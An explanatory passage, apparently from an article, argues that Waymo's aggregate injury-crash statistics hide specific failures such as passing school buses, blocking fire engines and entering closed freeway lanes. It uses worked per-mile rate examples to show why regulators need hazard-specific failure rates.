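Most of these failures did not cause a crash, so they are compatible with Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The injury count does not include a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or one that blocks a fire engine. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so it would not include a collision in a closed freeway lane.

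Waymo's overall injury-crash rate would barely have changed even if some of its school-bus violations had injured children. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations in the autumn of 2025, when Waymo's whole fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. That is roughly one recorded violation per million miles. If one in 100 violations had injured a child, the rate would have risen from 0.67 injury crashes per million miles to 0.68. The fleet would still look far safer than human drivers, although all the added injuries would be to children getting on or off a bus.

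Regulators need to know how often the cars fail when they encounter a specific hazard in order to judge it. If Waymo's cars had passed 10,000 freeway lane closures in the six weeks before the ban, 11 incidents would mean a failure rate of about one in 900. A commuter who passed one closure a day and failed at that rate would drive into a closed lane about every two and a half years.
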